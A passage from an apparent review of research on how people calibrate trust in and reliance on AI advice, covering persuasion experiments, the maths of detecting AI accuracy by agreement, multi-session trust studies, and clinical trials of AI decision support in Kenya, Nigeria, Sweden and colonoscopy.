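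Without feedback, people sometimes noticed that an argument was wrong. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had talked with the unhelpful AI were no more sceptical in the last conversation. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

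Some of this doubt showed up in questionnaires. In the second experiment, students rated how often the AI had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.0 for the AI that was always right and 4.0 for the one that was never right, but the students' behavior did not differ in this way.

People may have been easier to persuade in these experiments than they would be elsewhere, because they earned nothing for correct answers and the AI was trying to persuade them, whereas most AI errors are accidental. On the other hand, GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when it had to defend a false answer, which helped people resist. Five conversations in one session can't show what people would learn from months of use.

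### What agreement can reveal

A user who receives no feedback can still compare the AI's answers with their own. Let *h* be the user's accuracy and *p* the AI's. If a question has two possible answers and the user and the AI make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = *hp* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)

The agreement rate can be rewritten as (1 − *h*) + (2*h* − 1)*p*, where *h* is the user's accuracy and *p* is the AI's. The factor 2*h* − 1 determines how much agreement depends on the AI's accuracy. If the user is right half the time, the factor is zero and the agreement rate is 50% however accurate the AI is. As the user's accuracy rises above 50%, the agreement rate becomes a better indicator of the AI's accuracy.

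Suppose an AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%. The last column of the table shows how many cases a user would have to count before the fall, and again after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in agreement. The calculation uses the statistical standard that researchers apply to their experiments.

| User's accuracy alone | Agreement before | Agreement after | Cases to count in each period |
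|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 60% | 59% | 55% | about 2,400 |
| 85% | 81.5% | 67.5% | about 150 |

The people who most need an AI's help are therefore the least able to notice that it has got worse. People who are right less than half the time, as can happen on trick questions, would even agree with a poor AI more often than with a good one.

Jones and colleagues chose their questions to remove this cue, so that they could test whether people learned from the conversations themselves. In the first four conversations, everyone discussed two questions they had answered correctly and two they had answered wrongly, all with high confidence. The AI that was always right agreed with the two correct answers, and the one that was never right agreed with the two wrong ones. Both therefore agreed with the participant half the time, as did the AI that was right in half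 the conversations (the case where *h* = 0.5). Choosing questions at random would have done little to restore the cue, because students in the first two experiments answered only 49% of the 30 questions correctly.

The results therefore apply best to people asking about things they don't understand, which is a common reason to consult a chatbot. They don't show that a radiologist who reads 85% of images correctly would fail to notice that an AI is inaccurate.

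Agreement can mislead even a skilled user. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but users and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. The radiologist in the earlier example was right on 70% of 200 mammograms and agreed with the AI on 70%. The AI was right on 80%, but the formula would put its accuracy at 100%, because shared mistakes raised the agreement rate above what independent errors would produce.

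Users also have to know their own accuracy. Someone who is right 60% of the time but thinks they are always right will treat every disagreement as the AI's mistake. If the AI is right 95% of the time, this user will think it is right only 59% of the time. If the advice appears immediately, users may also never form an independent answer to compare with it.

A disagreement can also make people doubt themselves instead of the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 people looked at photographs of faces, estimated the chance that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI's opinion and could then revise their estimate. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", the way a source produces its messages.) Participants changed their estimates most when they held a strong opinion and the AI contradicted it, and hardly at all when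 the AI confirmed it. The study measured beliefs about the photographs, so it can't show whether disagreement also lowered trust in the AI.

Even without feedback, people can sometimes learn how good an adviser is from other clues in the advice. Jones and colleagues cite two examples from research on human advice. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's work, advisers estimated the dates of historical events. An absurd date or a very wide range could reveal that an adviser knew little, which a bare choice between two answers can't do. In Pescetelli and Yeung's work, people seem to have learned from how confident advisers were when agreeing with them.

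### When the AI gets worse

People can notice a large decline in an AI's accuracy without feedback. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, the simulated AI was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90%. The paper mentions feedback only for practice trials. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the session.

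Trust fell and distrust rose as the AI became less accurate. (The paper's abstract reports the opposite, but its results, discussion and conclusion all report that trust fell.) The first drop in accuracy, to 75%, made no clear difference to the ratings, which changed only after accuracy fell further.

The agreement formula may explain the delay. The reported *d′* values imply that participants were right on roughly two-thirds of the images without AI. At that level, they would agree with the AI on about 15 of 24 images when it was right 90% of the time, 14 at 75%, 13 at 60% and 12 at 45%. Nobody could reliably notice a difference of one image, though participants may also have seen some obviously wrong advice.

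Participants' trust did not recover after the AI's performance improved again, but they reported using its advice as much as they had at the start, and their own performance returned to its earlier level.

The kind of error the AI makes also matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more, because they are surprising. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written description. The AI failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI themselves, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

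Average bids fell only slightly as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error in ten to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the AI to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. But participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so their bids also reflected confidence in their own ability.

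Bids averaged 23 cents when the AI's errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a small difference that could be chance. Papenmeier and colleagues, whom Anthis and colleagues cite, had found that people rated a model as less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy. The new result suggests that these lower ratings may not always affect whether people use the AI.

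Anthis and colleagues showed participants every error, but without feedback people have to find the errors themselves, and errors on hard tasks are much harder to find. Suppose half of a user's cases are easy, and the user gets 95% of these right but only guesses on the hard half. An AI that is always right would agree with this user 72.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the easy cases, agreement falls to 63.5%. If it is wrong on a fifth of the hard cases instead, agreement stays at 72.5%, and the user can't distinguish it from a perfect AI.

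### Errors that users never hear about

The Epic sepsis model's poor performance, for example, is hard to see in daily work. The software estimates which hospital patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when independent researchers tested it on patients at a hospital that used it, its area under the curve was 0.63. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

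Sánchez notes that doctors can recognise an output that plainly contradicts what they see at the bedside. In this case, though, nobody noticed during routine use that the model's risk estimates no longer matched patients' overall outcomes. Noticing this required comparing scores and outcomes across many patients, and each doctor saw only a few. A missed case may not look like an AI error either, because if the model gives no warning and a nurse spots the sepsis, the staff are likely to think about the patient rather than the missing alert. Treatment can also make it hard to tell whether an alert was correct. If a doctor gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient recovers, the alert may have been false or the antibiotics may have worked.

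A study of trust calibration should therefore give users the same feedback they would get in the setting where researchers want to apply its results. Experiments that reveal the answer after every decision are a reasonable model of a programmer whose code passes or fails a test within seconds, but they would probably make hospital staff look better at learning an AI's reliability than they are. Experiments without feedback would probably make users look worse at this than they are if those users find out about some errors at work.

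Feedback in real use is often partial. In the earlier example of an AI used to screen 10,000 women, if the clinic calls back everyone the AI marks, follow-up tests will show that 40 marks were right and 398 were wrong. The clinic may not learn about the 10 cancers the AI missed until they cause symptoms or appear at the next screening, which may be years later. Radiologists there would soon learn to doubt the AI's marks but would have little reason to doubt the AI when it marks nothing. To reproduce this, an experiment would have to reveal the answers for women whom participants called back and withhold or delay the rest. Researchers could then randomly give another group complete feedback, as Jones and colleagues did in their third experiment, and measure how much the missing answers matter.

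## Studies that follow the same users for days or weeks

In most of the experiments described so far, each person used the AI for only one session. Some researchers bring the same people back days later and measure them again to see whether first impressions last, whether trust recovers after errors, and whether people stop using a system once the novelty wears off.

Measuring the same people twice also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 on a 7-point scale, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.3 points. If they compare two separate groups, each group needs about 250 people. If everyone answers twice and the two ratings correlate at 0.7, about 75 people are enough, because each person's tendency to rate high or low cancels out.

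Repeated measurement alone can't explain why people's use of an AI changes. If they use it less in the third week, they may have noticed its errors, become better at the task or got bored. Researchers need a comparison group whose AI stayed accurate. If use falls in that group too, errors are not the whole explanation.

Most studies with several sessions still use prepared cases, as single-session scenario studies do, so participants' decisions have no real consequences. The study of gig drivers is an exception, because the drivers were deciding when to work and their earnings depended on those decisions.

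### Three house searches in a week

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second chance for a first impression?*, had 201 crowd workers complete three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants searched a mock housing website twice for the one home out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They earned a £0.25 bonus for finding it. They could search by hand or press a button to see the system's suggestion, and they could check the suggested home's details before submitting it.

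Within a session, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. That made eight possible sequences over three sessions, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

Averaged over everyone, trust did not change from session to session. The session number accounted for 0.1% of the variation in ratings that the other effects left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.001). But the interaction between session and sequence accounted for 49% by the same measure. Trust rose in some groups and fell in others, and these changes cancelled out in the overall average.

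Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. Their main evidence is that people whose only good session came first gave higher trust ratings, averaged over the three sessions, than people whose only good session came last. The order made no clear difference among people who had two good sessions.

This comparison doesn't show that first impressions influence trust more than later ones, because a good first session can raise all three ratings and a good last session can raise only one. Suppose trust starts at 50 out of 100 and moves halfway towards 100 after a good session and halfway towards 0 after a bad one. Someone with a good session followed by two bad ones would report 75, 38 and 19, an average of 44. With the good session last, the ratings would be 25, 13 and 56, an average of 31. The average is higher when the good session comes first, even though this rule gives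 the most weight to recent sessions.

People's behavior at the start of the third session is a better test, because they did not yet know how good that day's suggestions would be. The table combines the groups that had the same experience up to that point.

| Session 1 | Session 2 | People | Opened the first suggestion in session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 51 | 75% |
| wrong | right | 52 | 65% |
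| right | wrong | 50 | 58% |
| wrong | wrong | 48 | 48% |

People were more likely to consult a system that had been right more often. The third row is slightly lower than the second, a difference that could easily be chance, but it would be higher if first impressions dominated. Groups of about 25 people are too small for fine comparisons, since 33% of one group and 63% of another opened the next suggestion when both had seen only wrong ones so far.

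The novelty did not appear to wear off over these five days. Among people whose system was always right, 77% opened the suggestion in the first search and 69% in the last, with little change in between. Among those whose system was always wrong, the share fell from 54% to 29%.

Opening a suggestion is only a request for advice. The next table shows how often people who opened a suggestion then submitted it, again combining groups with similar experience.

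| Session | Suggestions in session 1 | Submitted when right | Submitted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 51% | 10% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 36% |
| 2 | wrong | 57% | 8% |
| 3 | either | 75% | 11% |

A good first session made people much more likely to accept wrong suggestions two days later, but hardly more likely to accept right ones. Some of these people might have picked a wrong home anyway, so this may not all be over-reliance. Because people were randomly assigned to groups, the difference between 36% and 8% is hard to explain except by what happened in the first session, though the people who chose to open a suggestion may have differed between the groups.

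By the third session the effect had disappeared. Even people who had seen two sessions of right suggestions submitted only 11% of the wrong ones they opened. Practice may explain this, since participants found the right home in 78% of searches in the first session, 66% in the second and 92% in the third. By the end, most of them could probably tell when a suggestion didn't fit. People who had never seen a right suggestion before the third session submitted 70% of the right ones they then opened, compared with 51% for people in their first session. This difference can't come from having seen the system do well in earlier sessions.

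These participants could check a suggestion against a short list of requirements, so their task was more like the maze with a highlighted route than like a diagnosis. The three sessions also included only six searches in total. Many single-session experiments give people more experience with an AI than that, so the study's contribution is the two-day gaps between sessions.

### Early and late errors

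Patricia Kahr, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, has tracked trust and reliance over series of legal cases and, in a later experiment, over several sessions. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of high or low accuracy. Trust was higher with the accurate AI. People's stated trust in that AI rose over the series, but trust measured by their behaviour merely did not decline. With only a questionnaire, researchers would have seen signs of a growing dependence on the AI that people's decisions didn't clearly show.

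Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, found that trust in earlier rounds predicted both trust and reliance in later rounds, and that earlier reliance predicted later trust. They found much the same when they repeated the study. However, these correlations may partly reflect stable differences between people. Someone who is generally inclined to trust machines will report high trust in round 3 and again in round 10, even if nothing in round 3 influenced round 10. To separate such differences from the effect of one round on the next, researchers have to check whether a person who trusts the AI more than usual in one round also relies on it more than usual in the next.

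In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) studied whether the timing of an AI's errors matters. They had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from an AI that performed well overall but made an occasional error. Self-reported trust fell significantly after both early and late errors and recovered quickly in both cases. Reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

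Kahr and colleagues suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well and then tolerate the odd mistake. The Beta model described earlier also predicts a weaker reaction to late errors, without assuming any special tolerance. Starting from *a* = *b* = 2, an error after two successes lowers the AI's expected reliability from 0.67 to 0.57, while an error after ten successes lowers it only from 0.86 to 0.80. A smaller reaction to late errors can therefore be good calibration. Reliance may also have fallen after late errors by too little for the experiment to detect, since a significant fall in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't prove that the two falls differed.

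These experiments tracked people over a series of cases rather than over days. For the doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Kahr also ran a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. It varied the AI's performance, how the researchers described the AI, and how uncertain the task was.

From the thesis's studies, which also include interviews with logistics planners, Kahr concludes that trust and reliance are related but develop differently over time. Some early experiences acted as an anchor, so people were slow to adjust when the AI's performance changed and temporarily relied on it too much or too little. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with the AI. Kahr warns that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate. Users should return to their old level of reliance after one unlucky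 error, but not if the AI erred because a new type of delivery is beyond its abilities. A graph of recovering trust looks the same in both cases.

### When users' own answers move towards the AI's

Kyootai Lee and colleagues summarise their six longitudinal studies on corporate credit ratings in *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies). Participants completed 30 rounds and three sessions. In each round, they estimated a company's credit rating, saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They also received feedback on how accurate they and the AI had been.

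Accuracy rose from session to session, and so did people's relative dependence on the AI's advice. Most final answers still fell between the person's first estimate and the AI's, and tended to be closer to the person's own. People who moved further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors, which suggests that many were still using its advice too little. Replications with full-time employees gave broadly similar results. People stayed slightly closer to their own estimates when the adviser was human.

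In some rounds, participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year. They were much more likely to follow the AI when this score was close to the AI's estimate. That is sensible if the old score is independent evidence, but if the AI had used the same score to make its estimate, the agreement would be little reason for extra confidence.

The estimates users made before seeing the AI's advice moved closer to the AI's as the sessions went on. The usual measures of reliance treat these initial estimates as what users would have decided without the AI, but after several sessions the estimates may already reflect what users have learned from the AI.

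Suppose an AI underrates family-owned companies, and an analyst's own ratings of them are initially correct. In the first session, the analyst gives the right rating, sees the AI's lower one and switches, which counts as over-reliance. By the third session, the analyst has learned to rate these companies too low before seeing the AI's rating. The two agree from the start, so the appropriateness view excludes the case and the over-reliance rate falls. But the AI has done more damage, because the analyst would now make the error even without it.

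Feedback makes this less likely, because it would expose the error. It also offers a harmless explanation for what happened in the credit studies. If the AI was accurate, people who learned from the true ratings would move towards its estimates even if they weren't imitating it. Researchers could measure how much of the movement was ordinary learning by including a group that received the same feedback but no AI advice.

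### Gig drivers with their own earnings at stake

Chen and colleagues used the repeated design outside the laboratory. Their tool recommended which hours a driver should work, given the driver's availability and goals, and predicted the earnings. The predictions were averages of what drivers in the same city had earned at those times a month earlier. Drivers used the tool on seven days within two weeks. On each of these days, they received a schedule half an hour before they were due to be available and answered a short survey afterwards. They could ignore the schedule without losing any of their payment for taking part, which was up to $40.

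Average trust was 3.6 on a 5-point scale. Drivers who trusted the tool more before using it also trusted it more during the study, so a first impression did persist, though some of this may reflect a general willingness to trust such tools. Trust also rose over the seven days, but the pattern is odder than a simple rise. Each evening, drivers reported whether their earnings had been about the same as the tool predicted. The statistical model implies the following changes:

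- When earnings did not match the prediction, trust rose by 0.130 points for each day of use.
- When they did match, it rose by 0.130 − 0.121, or about 0.01 points.
- On day 1, trust was about 0.29 points higher if the prediction matched. By day 4 the difference had disappeared.

The growth in trust therefore came almost entirely from days when the prediction seemed wrong. This may be poor calibration, but there are other possible explanations. Mismatches included days when a driver earned more than the tool predicted, which may have pleased the driver. One bad prediction should also matter less after several days of use than it did at the start. Finally, only 34 of the 51 drivers finished all seven days, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who disliked the tool.

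The study's measure of reliance is harder to interpret. Drivers said each evening whether they intended to rely on the tool more, the same or less the next day, which the researchers scored as 1, 0 or −1. Anyone who didn't complete the next day's activities also scored −1. The score measures change, so a driver who always answered "the same" would score 0 whether they followed the whole schedule or none of it. The average was 0.04, so intended reliance hardly changed from one day to the next.

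The paper states in one place that reliance weakened over time and in another that it increased. Its model supports neither as a general description. For each day of use, the reliance score changed by roughly:

−0.220 + 0.058 × trust

(This leaves out a nonsignificant term for the prediction's accuracy.) At the average trust of 3.6, the result is about −0.01, almost no change. At a trust of 5 it is +0.07, and at a trust of 2 it is −0.10. Drivers who trusted the tool and drivers who didn't thus diverged in their reliance, though trust accounted for only about 10% of the variation in reliance.

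Chen and colleagues also randomly assigned drivers to four versions of the display. Before drivers had used the tool at work, average trust was 4.18 among those who saw a range of possible earnings and 3.34 among those who saw only an average. Trust was 3.37 among those who saw the range with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver" following the schedule would earn on average rather than what "you" will earn. Trust and reliance also seemed to decline less over time among drivers who saw the range without this wording, but these trends fell just short of statistical significance.

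An earlier version of the paper reported that the cautious wording, and a display that broke earnings down by day, led to higher reliance than the basic display. In the version published in 2025, neither has a clear effect. The earlier analysis scored reliance as yes or no, based on whether the driver intended to maintain or increase it, and used a different statistical model. Each display had only 12 to 14 drivers, so it isn't surprising that the result depended on these choices. Both versions report the same finding about trust before use.

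Seven drivers gave interviews afterwards. Three said that their first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. One lost trust because the lowest predictions seemed absurd, saying that no one would work for $4 or $5 an hour. Several kept to their usual hours but used the predictions as a target for their earnings. A measure of whether drivers followed or rejected the advice would not capture this kind of influence.

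The drivers made real decisions and got real feedback, but the study can't establish whether they relied on the tool appropriately. Suppose the tool recommends Friday evening and predicts $25 an hour, and a driver who works then earns $25 an hour. The prediction was accurate, but the advice was good only if the driver would have earned less at the time they would have chosen without it. Neither the driver nor the researchers can observe what the driver would have earned then.

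A large randomised trial could avoid part of this problem by comparing the average earnings of drivers with and without advice. The registry entry for *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making* (2025) describes a planned trial with 8,000 taxi drivers in a Chinese city, due to run until February 2026. Such a trial can show whether access to advice helps on average, but not which recommendations an individual driver should have rejected.

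### A month with a chatbot

Studies with other aims have followed much larger groups using general chatbots for weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who chose to use it more each day tended to do worse on all four, though heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

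Emotional dependence on a chatbot is different from reliance on its advice. A person may feel upset when a chatbot is unavailable but never act on what it recommends, while someone with no attachment to it may copy its tax advice without checking. The conversations also had no answer key. If someone asks whether to confront a friend, researchers can record the advice and whether the person took it, but they have no correct answer to score the decision against.

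Trials that record which chatbot people prefer, or how willing they are to take its advice, also don't show whether people trust it the right amount. People who become more willing to follow a chatbot over three weeks may have found that its advice is good, or they may have stopped checking it.

### How single-session results compare

The weak link between trust and reliance seems to last beyond a first session. The 10% figure for gig drivers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, close to the .25 that Spillner and colleagues found in a single session with simulated student records. People also remained reluctant to move all the way to the AI's answer through three sessions of credit ratings, even though they received feedback and would have been more accurate had they moved further.

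Trust seems to recover better after errors in the repeated studies than in some single sessions. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, trust stayed low after the AI's accuracy returned to 90%. In the house search study, people who had a bad first session followed by two good ones reported more trust after each good session. The two-day gaps between sessions may have helped, but a simpler explanation is that house hunters could check every suggestion and see that the system had improved, whereas people judging difficult images without feedback had little evidence of improvement. Kahr and colleagues also found a quick recovery within a single series of 14 cases, so people don't seem to need days to regain trust.

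It is less clear how long the effect of a good first session lasts. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with feedback, students who had seen an AI be right four times were easier to mislead in the next conversation. In the house-search study, a similar effect appeared two days later but was gone after another two days. These results don't show whether over-reliance generally fades with practice or only when wrong advice is easy to spot.

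None of these repeated studies tested the main remedies from single-session studies. Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong advice about food in one sitting, but a 30-second wait that makes people think on the first day may only make them impatient by the tenth. Or they might get used to forming their own view first and keep doing so after the wait is removed. Explanations that expose errors, such as the highlighted route through a maze, could also lose their effect if users stop looking at them. Testing these possibilities would take little more than repeating the original experiments with the same people a week later.

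None of the studies followed doctors checking an AI's output, and none tested the low error rates that matter most in a hospital. The house-search system was wrong for whole sessions at a time, which is easier to notice than one wrong suggestion in a hundred. It is therefore still unknown whether an experienced radiologist checks less carefully after a month with an AI that is almost always right, a change that only repeated measurement can detect.

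## What studies of AI in daily work have measured

Studies of AI in daily work mostly measure whether results improved, how often people used the tool, or what they think of it. Few can measure whether users followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, because live systems seldom record what the user would have decided alone. The evidence on whether people trust AI the right amount at work is therefore mostly indirect.

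### Language models in written cases and in clinics

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

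The doctors may have relied far too little on GPT-4, but nobody can count how often they rejected good advice, because they weren't asked for an answer before consulting it. The model alone beat the doctors without it by 16 percentage points. The confidence interval for the benefit of having GPT-4 runs from −4 to 8 points, so even at the upper end the doctors gained only half of what was available. However, they may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their own instructions to the model before running it alone, while the doctors wrote theirs on the spot, and 29 of the 50 had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never.

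In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a companion trial, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing five written cases, and those with GPT-4 did score higher. The benefit seems to depend on the task, even among written cases.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model with real patients. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

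Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with 57%. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

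*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. But when an expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the records, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, and of an appropriate treatment plan, were about 1.7 times as high with the tool.

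The raw rates, 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, seem to favour the officers without AI, but the trial's adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours those with it. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics, which had very different proportions of patients treated with the tool. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another had 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic tended to do worse whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is.

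Neither figure shows whether the tool helps patients, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, or no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Reliably detecting a true odds ratio of 0.77 would take about 40,000 patients, according to the sample-size formula used earlier and the researchers' allowance for similarity among one officer's patients.

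| | Goh and colleagues | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues (trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 doctors | 106 clinical officers | 103 clinical officers |
| How advice arrives | Doctor asks in their own words | Tool checks notes automatically | Tool checks notes automatically |
| Encouragement to use it | Access only | Coaching and personal feedback | No added incentives |
| Main measure | Marks for written reasoning | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
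| Result with and without AI | 76% and 74% | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% and 2.0% |

The first two columns don't show that language models help more with real patients than with written cases. Penda's officers had less training than the American doctors, so they probably had more to gain, and unlike the doctors, they didn't have to think of a question to ask.

The two Penda studies took place in almost the same clinics with nearly the same tool. Their results agree where they measured similar things, since the notes improved in both. The difference lies in the step from notes to patient outcomes. If half of all visits contain a treatment error but only 2% end in treatment failure within two weeks, most of those errors can't have led to a treatment failure in that time.

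### Better notes or better care

People who read only the notes may also overestimate how much care has improved. In the 2026 trial, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, and a fuller record looks like better care even if the patient receives the same treatment.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two Nigerian clinics examined real patients and wrote a care plan for each, then read a language model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers' plans did not affect the patients' care, so the study falls between a scenario study and a live deployment.

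After the AI advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and they were very satisfied with the advice. University doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the plans written with AI, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative after receiving the advice, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

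The study has each health worker's plan from before and after the advice, so it can measure reliance much more directly than the Penda trial. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. Recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that moved their plan closer to the doctor's (a *d′* near zero, in signal detection terms). The researchers had trained them to treat the advice as possibly flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with.

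The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, however, and the doctor sometimes had information that the health worker lacked. Some of the bad advice may have looked sensible to someone who hadn't heard about a particular symptom. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had noted, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

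The Nigerian result is a reason to doubt that Penda's error reductions were all real improvements in care, but it doesn't show that they were only improvements in writing. Penda's tool comments at several points during the visit, and a red alert about missing vital signs can lead an officer to measure them while the patient is still in the room. The Nigerian health workers received comments only after they had drafted a whole plan.

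### A good team result in breast screening

The MASAI trial, with about 106,000 Swedish women, is much stronger evidence that AI can improve results at work. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination. The final results, published in January 2026, also included cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. AI-supported screening had found 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both had a specificity of 98.5%. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

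These results are for the whole arrangement, not for decision support alone. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sorted the examinations, so that two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one read the rest, and it also gave the radiologists decision support. Sorting could improve detection even if radiologists ignored the AI's marks, because cancers are more common in the high-risk group and the prevalence effect suggests that readers miss fewer of them when they are common.

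Even if the whole gain came from decision support, it wouldn't show that the radiologists caught the AI's errors. Suppose an AI marks 850 of 1,000 cancers and misses the other 150. The table shows two imaginary teams that each find 805 cancers, or 80.5%, the same share as in the trial.

| | Found, of 850 the AI marked | Found, of 150 the AI missed | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 765 | 40 | 805 |
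| Team B | 680 | 125 | 805 |

Overall sensitivity can't distinguish Team A from Team B, but the teams need different help. Team A accepts 90% of the AI's correct marks but finds only 27% of the cancers the AI missed, so it needs help with searching unmarked images. Team B finds 83% of the missed cancers but dismisses a fifth of the correct marks, so it needs to take the marks more seriously. If the AI started to miss more cancers, for example after a change of scanner, Team A's results would suffer much more than Team B's.

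A total can also hide changes in opposite directions. In a test set used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists using AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed. The totals alone would show only a net loss of 23. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Together, these results correspond to a rise in *d′* from about 1.3 to 1.8 and a rise in the criterion from about −0.2 to +0.2. With AI, the radiologists were better at telling cancers from normal tissue, but they missed more cancers because they were also stricter about what they reported.

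Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could count the 39 and the 16 because radiologists read every examination both with and without AI. In MASAI, each woman's examination went through only one of the two procedures, so the results show how many cancers each procedure found, but not which cancers a radiologist would have found without the AI.

### When the user's own skill changes

Before-and-after comparisons can show whether people get worse at a task once they are used to AI. The best-known example, which Sánchez reviews, is a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the clinics introduced AI.

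There was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at those clinics around the same time, besides the season and the mix of patients, could have contributed. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the AI was off, because they had got used to its help. A hospital could correct that with a reminder, but doctors would need practice to rebuild lost skill.

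Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
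| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

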